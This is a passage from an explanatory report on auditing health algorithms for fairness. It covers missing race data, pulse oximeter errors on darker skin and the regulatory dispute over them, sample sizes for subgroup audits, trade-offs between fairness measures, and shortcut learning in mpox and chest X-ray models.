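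National gaps between groups changed less, because the figures for most groups were too low. Local results were less reliable. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data for the same quarter showed a gap of more than five points. At individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than ten points. A clinic checking whether its own tool is fair is therefore more likely to be misled than a national agency.

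The team also tried to fill the gaps by estimating race from first name, surname and address. On a scale where 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, this method scored 94 at identifying Hispanic patients but only 68 at identifying American Indian and Alaska Native patients. It made estimated rates more accurate for all six outcomes, but significantly improved the estimated gaps between groups for only three.

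Some patients' race is never recorded. Gosciak and colleagues had to leave out about 900,000 patients with no usable entry for race. When such data are missing, an auditor can check whether a conclusion would hold across the plausible range of values. For example, 0.4% of the COVID Symptom Study app's users were recorded as Black, but the true share could in theory be as high as 28.8% if everyone with no recorded ethnicity were Black, though that upper extreme is implausible.

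Forecasters have a similar problem when case counts do not include race. In *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization*, Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues (2026) labelled each US county by its largest racial group so they could compare a model's errors across groups. This gave 2,825 White counties, 127 Black, 126 Hispanic and 6 Asian. A Black resident of a county labelled White therefore counts towards the White result, and the Asian result depends on only six counties. Their correction made errors in Asian and Black counties more similar to those in White counties, but average errors rose in all four groups.

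An auditor can limit the damage from late records by publishing the share that is missing and repeating the audit on a date fixed in advance. Gosciak and colleagues warn that slow reporting could make a clinic's results look better, whether or not anyone intends it, and the fixed date makes it harder for the clinic to benefit in this way. Better software may also help, since patients at practices that automated their billing and other administration were less likely to have late records.

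### Collecting data about people who fear its use

Asking everyone for their ethnicity and migration status would make audits easier, but it could drive away people who already fear that their health data will reach the authorities. After the dispute over police access in Singapore, a promise to use the answers only for fairness checks may convince few of them. Gosciak and colleagues found little sign that reluctance to answer explained the delays in their data. But they studied people who had gone to a doctor and eventually had a race on record, so their result does not cover those who stayed away.

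Some audits need no new personal records. Coston and colleagues compared totals for each polling place without linking any phone to a voter. A ministry can likewise compare an app's totals by district with a separate, voluntary survey, then delete the survey answers after the audit. This reveals less about individuals than adding an ethnicity field to the app would, but it can miss gaps between neighbours, as SafeGraph's method did.

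Suppressing small counts protects privacy but can remove small groups from the data. Meta removes any count below 10 users from the movement data that Chin and colleagues used. If a source covers 7.5% of people, SafeGraph's average, a group needs about 133 members in an area for 10 of them to appear (10 ÷ 0.075). If the source covers the group at half that rate, the group needs about 267. The rule therefore hides poorly covered groups more often. An auditor can combine neighbouring areas or several weeks of data until the counts are large enough, which loses local detail but keeps the group in the audit.

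## Checking whether a sensor works on every skin tone

A dataset can include a patient but contain wrong values for her because a sensor measured her inaccurately. Reweighting the data and completing demographic records don't correct these errors. The problem can affect any sensor that relies on light, including the cameras used for photo-based skin diagnosis. Researchers have studied it most in pulse oximeters, the finger clips patients use for home monitoring.

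### How a finger clip estimates oxygen

The clip shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger and measures how much of each comes out. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs less red light and more infrared light when it is carrying oxygen. The relative absorption of the two therefore indicates the oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen.

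Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, so the device has to isolate the arteries. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, and the light that gets through dips slightly. For each colour, the device divides the dip by the steady level of light. It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

*R* = (red dip ÷ steady red light) ÷ (infrared dip ÷ steady infrared light)

A calibration curve converts *R* into an oxygen saturation percentage. Manufacturers produce the curve by lowering healthy volunteers' blood oxygen and comparing *R* with the levels measured in blood samples. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25*R*, which gives 94% when *R* is 0.64. If *R* were measured 0.06 too low, an error of less than a tenth of its value, the reading would rise to 95.5%.

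Melanin, the dark pigment in skin, does not pulse, so in theory it shrinks the dip and the steady light in the same proportion and the division cancels it out. But it may not cancel completely. Melanin absorbs more red light than infrared, and *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* notes that this may make oximeters overestimate saturation, although the size of the effect needs more study. One possible reason is that the red lamp emits a narrow band of wavelengths instead of a single one, and melanin filters out more of the shorter ones, so the light that reaches the blood no longer matches the calibration curve. Melanin also weakens the signal, which could make errors from poor circulation or movement worse.

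### From race to measured skin tone

The problem became widely known in 2020, when Michael Sjoding, who also co-wrote the undertesting paper, and colleagues published a comparison of oximeter readings and blood samples in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to a summary by the trade publication MedTech Dive, Black patients were about three times as likely as White patients to have low blood oxygen that the oximeter did not detect, which doctors call occult hypoxaemia. A 2022 study in *JAMA* found that oximeter errors had delayed Black and Hispanic patients' eligibility for COVID-19 treatment.

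Retrospective studies like these often rely on race because hospital records include it but not skin tone. But race is a poor proxy for the skin pigment that the light passes through. Suppose an oximeter reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin and correctly on all other skin, and 60% of a hospital's Black patients and none of its White patients have skin that dark. A comparison by race would find an average gap of 0.9 points, which understates the error for the patients affected and implies an error for the other 40% of Black patients, whose readings are correct.

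Comparing only Black and White patients also leaves out everyone else with dark skin. The EquiOx study enrolled 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco between 2022 and 2024, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* (2025). MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* reports that the oximeters read too low on average in every racial group, by 2.4 points for White patients, 1.9 for Hispanic patients, 1.5 for Black patients and 1.4 for Asian patients. Relative to true oxygen levels, average readings were therefore about one point higher for both Black and Asian patients than for White patients.

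Judging skin by eye is not much better. Many studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, and Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ* points out that this is not the same as colour. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (Leeb, Auchus and colleagues, 2024) compared assessors' Fitzpatrick ratings with instrument measurements and found that the ratings often wrongly put people in the dark category. A study that includes people with lighter skin in its "dark" group can underestimate the gap in accuracy between skin tones.

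The instrument is a spectrophotometer, which shines light on the skin and measures what comes back. Two of its outputs are lightness, *L\**, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and yellowness, *b\**. Researchers combine them into the individual typology angle, or ITA:

ITA = arctan[(*L\** − 50) ÷ *b\**]

Skin with a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 15 has an angle of 45°, which counts as light. Skin with a lightness of 35 and the same yellowness has an angle of −45°, which counts as dark because it is below −30°. The angle depends on where on the body someone measures it, and researchers have not agreed on the best place.

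### EXAKT: five home oximeters

The NHS lent oximeters to patients in England through a scheme called COVID Oximetry @home. It told them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less and to go to the emergency department at 92% or less. A patient whose true saturation was 92% would see 95% if her oximeter read three points too high, and so might do neither.

After the NHS raised concerns about accuracy, a public research funder commissioned the EXAKT study to test five of the scheme's devices. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 903 patients on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024. These patients already had a tube in an artery for blood tests. Just before taking a routine sample, staff put two of the five devices on fingers of the same hand and recorded the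 readings, then measured the true saturation in the blood. This produced 11,018 pairs of readings from 5,656 blood samples.

Martin and colleagues measured skin tone on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer and deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin. The final sample had 150 patients with dark skin, 305 with brown, 198 with tan, 139 with intermediate and 111 with light or very light skin. To summarise the results, they used a statistical model to compare a typical patient with dark skin (an angle of −44°) and a typical patient with light skin (46°) at the same true saturation.

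All five devices gave higher readings on darker skin, by between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points on average. The gap was much larger in how often they missed low oxygen. When true saturation was 92% or less, the devices still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for the patient with darker skin, depending on the device, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for the patient with lighter skin.

The highest figures in those two ranges, 62.2% of cases missed on darker skin and 26.9% on lighter skin, belong to the same device. If the device that missed 62.2% on darker skin had missed fewer than 26.9% on lighter skin, its gap would have exceeded 35.3 points, the largest on any device. If 100 patients with darker skin and 100 with lighter skin each took one reading on this device, and all had a true saturation of 92% or less, about 62 with darker skin and 27 with lighter skin would get a reading that indicated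 no action was needed, a difference of 35 patients per 100.

Results differed even more between devices than between skin tones. Patients with darker skin were missed less often on the device that performed best for them (7.6%) than patients with lighter skin were on the worst device (26.9%).

These figures describe single readings, and patients at home usually take several a day. Repeating a reading helps if the error is random, but a device that consistently reads too high on someone's skin will probably do so again an hour later. EXAKT also did not measure harm. Nobody knows how many patients in the scheme stayed at home because of a false reading, and even the scheme's overall effect has been difficult to evaluate.

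### How one point becomes dozens of missed patients

An average error of 1.5 points moves many readings from patients with low oxygen across a threshold, because those readings are already close to it. Most readings overall are too far from a threshold for an error of that size to move them across.

Suppose device A's readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two thirds fall within 2 points of that average. For patients with a true saturation of 92%, the average reading is 92.5% on lighter skin and 94% on darker skin. The display rounds to whole numbers, so it shows 95% or more whenever the unrounded reading is at least 94.5%. That happens for 16% of these patients with lighter skin and 40% of those with darker skin.

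False alarms, by contrast, are more common on lighter skin. All of EXAKT's devices tended to read too low at high saturations, so a higher reading on darker skin was often closer to the truth. Suppose healthier patients with a true saturation of 96% average 95% on device A if they have lighter skin and 96.5% if they have darker skin. Then 40% of those with lighter skin get a reading that wrongly prompts them to seek help, compared with 16% of those with darker skin. Device B in the table is the same but reads 2 points lower for everyone.

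| Invented example, per 100 patients | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Device A: low oxygen missed | 16 | 40 |
| Device A: false alarms | 40 | 16 |
| Device B: low oxygen missed | 2 | 11 |
| Device B: false alarms | 77 | 50 |

Device B misses far fewer patients in both groups than device A but sends many more healthy people to a doctor. It also has the larger ratio between the groups, since it misses patients with darker skin more than four times as often as those with lighter skin, compared with two and a half times for device A. Among the five real devices in EXAKT, the ratio ranged from 2.3 to 7.1, and the device that missed the most patients had the lowest ratio. A buyer who looked only for the smallest ratio would have picked that device.

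The standard measure of accuracy hides the problem too. Regulators use the root mean square error, known as A<sub>rms</sub>, which combines the average error with the random scatter:

A<sub>rms</sub> = √(average error² + scatter²)

For device A at a true saturation of 92%, A<sub>rms</sub> is √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.1 on lighter skin and √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 on darker skin. Both are below the usual American limit of 3, although the device misses two and a half times as many patients with darker skin as with lighter skin. Martin and colleagues also found that random scatter dominated A<sub>rms</sub> in practice, and that A<sub>rms</sub> showed no consistent pattern across skin tones.

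### Patients on ventilators and patients at home

EXAKT tested home devices on critically ill patients, who often have low blood pressure or take drugs that narrow their blood vessels. Both reduce blood flow to the fingers, and earlier research found that poor blood flow makes the skin-tone error worse. The gap could therefore be smaller among patients at home. The A<sub>rms</sub> in EquiOx was 3.9, worse than in healthy adults, which also suggests that illness affects accuracy.

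However, readings taken at home have their own sources of error. Poor circulation, cold fingers and nail polish can affect a reading, according to a 2021 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) safety notice. At home, there is no nurse to notice these problems. Movement probably adds to the error.

Tests on healthy people make it unlikely that critical illness alone explains EXAKT's result. Leeb and colleagues lowered the blood oxygen of 34 healthy volunteers and tested 11 popular fingertip devices on them. Nine performed worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest. The size of the gap at home remains uncertain, especially at very low saturations, because only 95 of EXAKT's 5,656 blood samples were below 88%.

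### Stricter tests and the dispute over them

Most oximeters now in use reached the market under rules whose tests could hardly have detected the fault. The 2017 edition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard required a test on only 10 people and did not mention skin tone. According to Medical Brief, earlier FDA guidance also called for 10 people, about 15% of them with dark skin, which means one or two people.

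In January 2025 the FDA proposed much stricter tests in a draft, FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). It recommends that a manufacturer:

- recruit at least 150 healthy adults and lower their oxygen in a laboratory, collecting at least 3,000 pairs of readings at saturations from 70% to 100%;
- grade each person's forehead against the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, and measure ITA with an instrument on the forehead and at the sensor;
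- draw at least a quarter of the participants from each of three bands of the Monk scale, with at least half of the darkest band at an angle of −50° or below;
- show that A<sub>rms</sub> is below 3%, and that the average error differs between skin tones by less than 1.5 points at saturations above 85% and less than 3.5 points below that.

A study of 150 people would therefore include at least 38 in the darkest band, 19 of them with very dark skin. The limits on differences between skin tones apply to both the three Monk bands and a 100° change in ITA.

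Device makers objected that the tests would be too large. *Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that more than 50 organisations and companies commented on the draft. The trade associations AdvaMed and MDMA called the figure of 150 participants arbitrary and preferred the 24 in ISO's planned revision. They warned that too few laboratories could run such large studies, which could cause a shortage of oximeters. AdvaMed added that makers of home devices might avoid the tests by selling their devices as "wellness" products, which the FDA does not review.

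The concern about laboratories is hard to assess from outside, but there is evidence that small studies give unreliable results. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* compared 34 oximeters under the old and the expected new rules. With groups of 24 volunteers, 28 devices met the 2017 ISO limit, 21 met the expected ISO criteria and only one met the expected FDA criteria. In simulations, 18 of the 34 could either pass or fail depending on which volunteers were chosen. A manufacturer could therefore pass by luck, or by repeating the study until its device passed. Small groups also make it hard to prove that a gap is below the limit, so the single pass under the expected FDA criteria exaggerates how bad the devices are. More devices passed with larger groups.

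Other critics consider the draft too weak. The American Medical Association wanted labels to warn users when a device is known to be inaccurate on some skin tones, but the draft calls only for clear information on whether the maker tested it across skin tones. Martin and colleagues object to the limit of 1.5 points, which is at the top of the range they found in devices that missed many more patients with darker skin. The limit is slightly stricter than it looks, because a manufacturer must show with statistical confidence that the gap is below 1.5 points, so a device with a measured gap of 1.4 points and a margin of error of 0.3 would fail. But a device with a gap of 1 point could pass, and in the invented example that gap would still raise the number of missed patients from 16 to 31 per 100.

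The guidance has moved slowly, and even a final version would not be legally binding. It was still a draft in October 2026, and the FDA placed the final version among its second-tier priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, which it publishes if resources permit, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency accepted comments on its priorities until 30 November.

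ISO finished first, publishing *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) in April 2026. The new edition requires more participants with a wider range of skin tones, lowers the permitted A<sub>rms</sub> and makes manufacturers calculate how the average error changes with skin pigmentation. The UK regulator expects oximeters to meet the ISO standard but does not require it.

### What a health service can do with the devices it has

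New rules will not replace the oximeters already in homes and clinics. The FDA draft asks makers of devices on the market to retest them, and the agency plans to publish a list of those labelled as performing equally across skin tones, according to MedTech Dive. Until the list is published, buyers have to ask manufacturers for the data.

Choosing a better device is probably the most effective step, because the five devices in EXAKT differed widely. Large gaps between skin tones are not inevitable. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pooled more than 10,000 readings of one device from nine studies, and the only statistically significant gap between dark and light skin was 0.28 points, at saturations of 70% to 80%. But a manufacturer's general claim of accuracy is not enough, because Leeb and colleagues found that some devices did not perform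 as claimed.

A health ministry with 500 oximeters to lend should ask the manufacturers how often each model misses low oxygen and how often it raises a false alarm, at the ministry's own threshold and for each band of measured skin tone. If a manufacturer doesn't know, a hospital can measure these rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 16% and 40%, the hospital needs about 50 people with low oxygen in each skin-tone group, and each of them needs an arterial blood test.

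Changing the threshold adds no manufacturing cost. If the threshold for seeking help on device A were 95% instead of 94% for patients with darker skin, the device would miss 23 per 100 of them instead of 40, and false alarms among them would rise from 16 to 31 per 100. Both figures would then be close to those for lighter skin. But someone has to decide which patients get the higher threshold. Race is a poor proxy for skin tone, so using it would bring back the errors it causes, and few homes have a spectrophotometer to measure skin tone directly. The right adjustment also varies with the device and the true saturation, so Martin and colleagues concluded that their results could not support one set of advice for all oximeters. Raising the threshold for everyone avoids sorting patients by skin tone, but on device A it would increase false alarms among those with lighter skin from 40 to 60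 per 100, and clinics in an epidemic may not have the staff to respond to them.

Martin and colleagues instead advise giving more weight to trends than to single readings, particularly for patients with darker skin. Comparing today's reading with yesterday's largely removes a consistent error. On device A, when true saturation falls from 96% to 92%, the reading falls by 2.5 points on both lighter skin (from 95% to 92.5%) and darker skin (from 96.5% to 94%). The device understates the fall for both groups because its error shifts upwards by 1.5 points as true saturation drops (from −1 to +0.5 on lighter skin, and from +0.5 to +2 on darker skin). An app that alerts only when the reading drops by 4 points would therefore alert too late.

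Random error also affects trends more than single readings, because a change combines the errors of two readings. Averaging three readings each time would reduce it. Lending the oximeter early would also help, because a patient who first uses it when she is already short of breath has no normal reading to compare with. A steady reading is still not a reason to discount symptoms. If the hypothetical symptom app lowers its risk estimate for a breathless user because the oximeter reads 95%, the oximeter's error carries over into the app's advice.

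Better oximeters are arriving, but most of the evidence for them comes from their makers. In June 2026 Medtronic announced FDA clearance for a hospital oximetry system with new signal processing, which the company says it tested across the full range of skin tones. Philips obtained clearance for a redesigned clip sensor soon afterwards and reports an A<sub>rms</sub> of 1.6%, with accuracy differing by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin. *Experimental Pulse Oximeter Accurate Regardless Of Skin Tone, Researchers Say* (Thompson, 2026) describes ChromaSense, an oximeter being developed at Tufts University. HospiMedica's *Adaptive Pulse Oximeter Improves Oxygen Measurement Across Skin Tones* reports that it came within 2.87% of blood measurements in healthy volunteers whose oxygen the researchers lowered, with no visible effect of skin tone. That only just meets the 3% limit, so the device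 may be equally accurate across skin tones and still miss many patients near a threshold. A health service considering any of the three for home use would need to know the miss rate at its own threshold, measured in people who are ill.

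## Measuring a model's errors group by group

Faults in a label, dataset or sensor affect the advice a model gives patients. A subgroup audit measures this effect by comparing the advice with the true outcome in each group. The calculation is easy, but an auditor who just splits the results by ethnicity will usually have too few infected people in the smaller groups to measure errors reliably, or will make so many comparisons that some gaps appear by chance.

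### Choices to make before seeing the results

The auditor first identifies the action the model triggers and the threshold for triggering it. Developers often report the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen infected person a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a model can have the same AUC in two groups and still miss far more infections in one of them. For the hypothetical symptom app, the audit should check the rule the app uses, such as offering a test to anyone with an estimated risk above 10%, in the version that users have on their phones.

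The auditor then chooses which groups to compare, starting with those the model could plausibly harm because of how it works. Age matters if the model relies on loss of smell, skin tone if it uses a camera or an oximeter, and language if it asks written questions. Some faults appear only when two characteristics are considered together. Suppose the model detects 90% of infections in younger women and older men but 60% in younger men and older women, with equal numbers of infections in all four groups. Its sensitivity is then 75% for women, for men, for younger people and for older people, so separate checks by sex and by age show no difference.

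Each extra comparison raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of flagging a gap that does not exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Auditors can limit this by naming a few main comparisons in advance, widening the confidence intervals to account for how many there are, and checking any other gap on new data.

Finally, the ministry has to decide how large a gap would matter. If 2,000 infected members of a group use the app during a wave, a sensitivity ten percentage points lower means 200 more missed infections. The ministry should agree on this threshold with clinicians and members of the group before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to call whatever gap it finds small.

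### How many infected people an audit needs

Suppose the ministry wants to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of infected people it needs in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

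where *p* and *q* are the two sensitivities and *m* is their average. With 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, the square brackets contain 0.99 + 0.42 = 1.41, and *n* is 1.41² ÷ 0.01, or about 199.

Sensitivity is estimated only from infected users. If a group makes up 4% of users and 5% of its members are infected, only one user in 500 is an infected member of the group. Finding 199 of them takes about 99,500 users, all with a reliable test result. To detect a five-point gap in sensitivity (90% against 85%), the ministry would need 686 infected people per group, which would take 343,000 users.

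Few ministries will have that many, but some designs need fewer. The figure of 199 assumes equal numbers of infected people in both groups, whereas an audit of all users would include far more from the majority. If the majority has 24 infected people for each one in the small group, the audit needs only about 91 infected people from the small group, which cuts the total to about 45,500 users.

The ministry can also recruit people at test sites. If 20% of people tested at clinics that serve the group are positive, recruiting about 1,000 of them would yield 199 infected people, provided they all enter their symptoms in the app before they get their results. People who seek a test probably have clearer symptoms than other infected users, so this design may overstate sensitivity. The ministry could also combine data from several weeks or regions, although the disease may change over those weeks.

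If a group is still too small to measure precisely, the auditor should publish the confidence interval and call the group untested. For example, if the app flags 24 of 30 infected people in a group, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%, so the app might miss anywhere from one infected person in ten to more than one in three. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets such a rule in advance. It compares groups only where each has at least 100 records, including at least ten expected cases and ten expected non-cases, and reports the rest as untested.

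Published studies often fall short of these numbers. *Baseline predictors for 28-day COVID-19 severity and mortality among hospitalized patients* tested how well oxygen readings on admission, adjusted for the oxygen a patient was receiving, identified severe illness. Sensitivity was 72.7% in 44 Black patients and 79.9% in 159 White patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few patients, the true sensitivity for Black patients could be from about 22 points lower to 7 points higher than for White patients.

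Even large studies can have small subgroups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a review of 545 studies that tested commercial AI products for radiology. Only 77 gave results by subgroup, and 67% of the datasets for tuberculosis products were at risk of being too small to compare the sexes.

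### Why the measures conflict

For each group, the auditor reports the number of infected people, the sensitivity, the false positive rate and the calibration, with confidence intervals. To check calibration, the auditor sorts the group's members into bands of predicted risk. Suppose one band contains 150 people whose predicted risks average 15%, and 33 of them (22%) turn out to be infected. The 95% interval for the infection rate, from 16% to 29%, excludes 15%, so the model underestimates the group's risk in that band.

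A model can look fair on one of these measures and unfair on another. In this invented example, two groups of 1,000 people have different infection rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 200 | 100 |
| Infected and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Not infected but flagged | 160 | 80 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80% | 80% |
| **Share of alerts that are correct** | 50% | 50% |
| **False positive rate** | 20% (160 of 800) | 8.9% (80 of 900) |

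The app finds the same share of infections in both groups, and an alert is equally trustworthy in both, but an uninfected person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm. No one has made a mistake. The three measures are linked by

false positive rate = sensitivity × (infected ÷ uninfected) × (wrong alerts ÷ correct alerts)

so if the infection rates differ and the other two measures are equal, the false positive rates must differ. Lowering the threshold for group B until its false positive rate is also 20% would produce 180 false alarms. Even if the app then caught all 100 infections, only 36% of its alerts in group B would be correct.

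Similarly, a model generally cannot be calibrated within each group and also have equal error rates across groups, unless the groups have the same rate of disease or the model predicts perfectly. Modenesi and colleagues cite proofs of this by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues.

Theorists disagree about which property to give up. Modenesi and colleagues favour calibration, because decisions act on the predicted risk and a risk of 20% should mean the same for everyone. Error rates also depend on how risk is spread within a group. Suppose a model gives only two scores, 50% and 5%, both accurate in each group, and the app flags everyone who scores 50%. If 200 of the 1,000 people in group A and 100 of the 1,000 in group B get that score, the app catches 100 of 140 infections in group A (71%) but only 50 of 95 in group B (53%). The app could close the gap by flagging more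 people in group B, but it would then flag some whose risk is 5% while ignoring people in group A with the same risk.

The case for equal error rates is that calibration is too easy to achieve. If the model had so little information about group B that it gave every member the group's average risk of 9.5%, it would still be calibrated, but the app would flag nobody and miss all 95 infections. Low sensitivity can be a sign that the model has poor information about a group, perhaps because its members rarely see a doctor.

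The decision a tool informs often determines which measure matters most. As with the symptom app, sensitivity matters most when an alert brings a free test, and the false positive rate matters more when an alert means unpaid isolation. Calibration matters most when a doctor sees the predicted risk and weighs it against other information.

The recorded outcome can also make error rates misleading. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested three common models on 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. In both states the models missed a larger share of readmissions among White patients and wrongly flagged a larger share of Black patients. Hospitals use such flags to offer extra support, but these error rates do not necessarily mean that the models favour Black patients. Wang and colleagues warn that the rates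 may also reflect gaps in care. A patient who falls ill again but cannot get back to hospital counts as a false positive, although she did need help.

### Mpox photographs

Mpox causes distinctive skin lesions, and the 2022 outbreak led several teams to build models that recognise them in phone photographs. *A deep-learning algorithm to classify skin lesions from mpox virus infection* (Thieme, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on 518 photographs of mpox and 12,045 of other skin conditions. It was tested on 158 other mpox photographs and 126,477 of other conditions. The model detected 91% of the mpox images and wrongly flagged 10.2% of the rest.

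Thieme and colleagues describe the model's performance as "robust across various skin tones". Sensitivity ranged from 85.7% to 100% across the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, but the test set contained only one mpox image of type VI, the darkest skin. The model classified that image correctly, but a single correct result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere between 2.5% and 100%. The researchers used 97 of their 98 mpox images of type VI skin for training because they drew the test images from a few sources from the 2022 outbreak. Mpox is endemic in Central and West Africa, so sensitivity most needed testing in people with the darkest skin.

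Thousands of images of other conditions had a skin type on record, which was enough to compare false positives. The model wrongly flagged 7.4% of images of the lightest skin, 12.1% of type V and 13.9% of type VI. The gap between the lightest and darkest types is unlikely to be due to chance. Thieme and colleagues suggest that inflammation around a lesion is harder to detect on dark skin. The mix of diseases may also contribute, since the false positive rate was 34.6% for chickenpox and 6.5% for allergic contact dermatitis. Comparing skin types within each disease would help separate the two explanations.

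The team's web app, PoxApp, recommended an mpox test when it detected a lesion. It used a smaller version of the model that could run on phones. The figures by skin tone come from the larger version, so an audit of the app would have to test the smaller one.

Later work has not filled the gap. Aboshosha, Ul Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models*, tested models on 876 public photographs, using only original images and not splitting related ones between the training and test sets. Their best system was right 87% of the time, while some studies with looser methods report more than 99%. Because the photographs had no skin-tone labels, the team could not compare groups. *Mpox lesion counting with semantic and instance segmentation methods* used photographs from the Democratic Republic of the Congo that were all of type VI skin. However, it had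 only 66 photographs, from 18 patients, and the task was to count lesions rather than diagnose mpox.

### Chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers hoped AI could detect the infection in chest X-rays while laboratory tests were scarce. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) ran one such model live in 12 Minnesota hospitals for *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance*. Its AUC was above 0.95 on public images but only 0.70 in the hospitals.

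In both the live test and one at Emory University, the model worked better for non-White patients than for White patients. It did best in Asian patients, with an AUC of 0.94, although the interval ran from 0.86 to 1. The main live period included only 258 infected patients across all groups. The model was better at recognising severe disease, so if non-White patients tended to arrive at hospital sicker, its AUC would be higher for them even if it detected disease of the same severity equally well in every group. Sun and colleagues do not settle whether that happened.

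Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 NHS centres, then tested the models on other NHS patients, including a separate set from Leeds, and on patients from a Spanish hospital. The models did about as well as radiologists on NHS patients but poorly on the Spanish images. They worked better for men than for women, and often failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases.

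The evidence on insurance, which researchers use as a rough proxy for income, comes from models for other chest conditions. *CheXclusion (2020)* trained classifiers for 14 diagnoses on three public datasets and found gaps in sensitivity by race, sex, age and insurance. For most datasets and characteristics, the gaps were not significantly related to a group's share of the disease cases, so adding cases from a group might not close them. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers (2022)* describes a later study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, in which models were often more likely to wrongly label sick patients from disadvantaged groups as healthy.

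Larger models do not necessarily perform more equally across groups. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* examined classifiers built on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. Their performance gaps by sex and race were substantially larger than those of a conventional model.

### When a model reads the scanner

Part of the fall from 0.95 to 0.70 probably came from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that appears alongside the disease in its data but is unrelated to it. Most of the public COVID-19 images that Sun and colleagues used came from Spain, and all the public images without COVID-19 came from American collections that predate the pandemic. A model could score well on these images by recognising where each was taken.

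For example, suppose hospitals X and Y each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 90% of those from X and 10% of those from Y show COVID-19. A model that ignores the lungs and simply labels every image from X as positive and every image from Y as negative is right 90% of the time. It does just as well on new images from the same two hospitals, but its answers are useless at a third hospital.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used techniques that reveal which features drive a prediction. They found that recent COVID-19 models relied on confounding features and failed in new hospitals. They also warn that a model can pass a test on outside data without detecting the disease itself, because two hospitals may share a practice, such as using portable machines for their sickest patients, that makes the same shortcut work in both.

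Shortcuts cause bias when groups use different hospitals. If a poorly funded clinic has an old scanner, and the model associates that scanner's images with healthy people, the model will miss infections there. If most of the clinic's patients are Black, the audit will show a racial gap, but adding Black patients from better-equipped hospitals to the training data may not close it.

Directing a model to the relevant part of an image can help it recognise disease. *Using AI to Differentiate Mpox From Common Skin Lesions* describes a classifier from Melbourne that recognised 55 of 70 mpox images at first, and 66 after the researchers made it focus on the lesion. But Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts, and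 cropping the image to the lungs does not remove them.

### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

Developers can look for shortcuts before they train a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. It calculates two quantities for each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph. Utility measures how strongly the attribute is associated with the label. Detectability measures how well a model can infer the attribute from the image or text. An attribute that is high on both is a likely shortcut, because a model can detect it and use it to predict the label.

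The researchers applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin images that developers use to train cancer classifiers. Some of the results were:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size probably indicate which clinic or camera produced a picture. Drenkow and colleagues estimate that a model relying on such a shortcut could lose about 0.2 of its AUC in the worst case, falling from 0.9 to 0.7, for example. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, explained that cancer clinics often place a ruler beside a growth, so a model may learn to associate rulers and good cameras with cancer, then work poorly for people who send in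 a phone picture.

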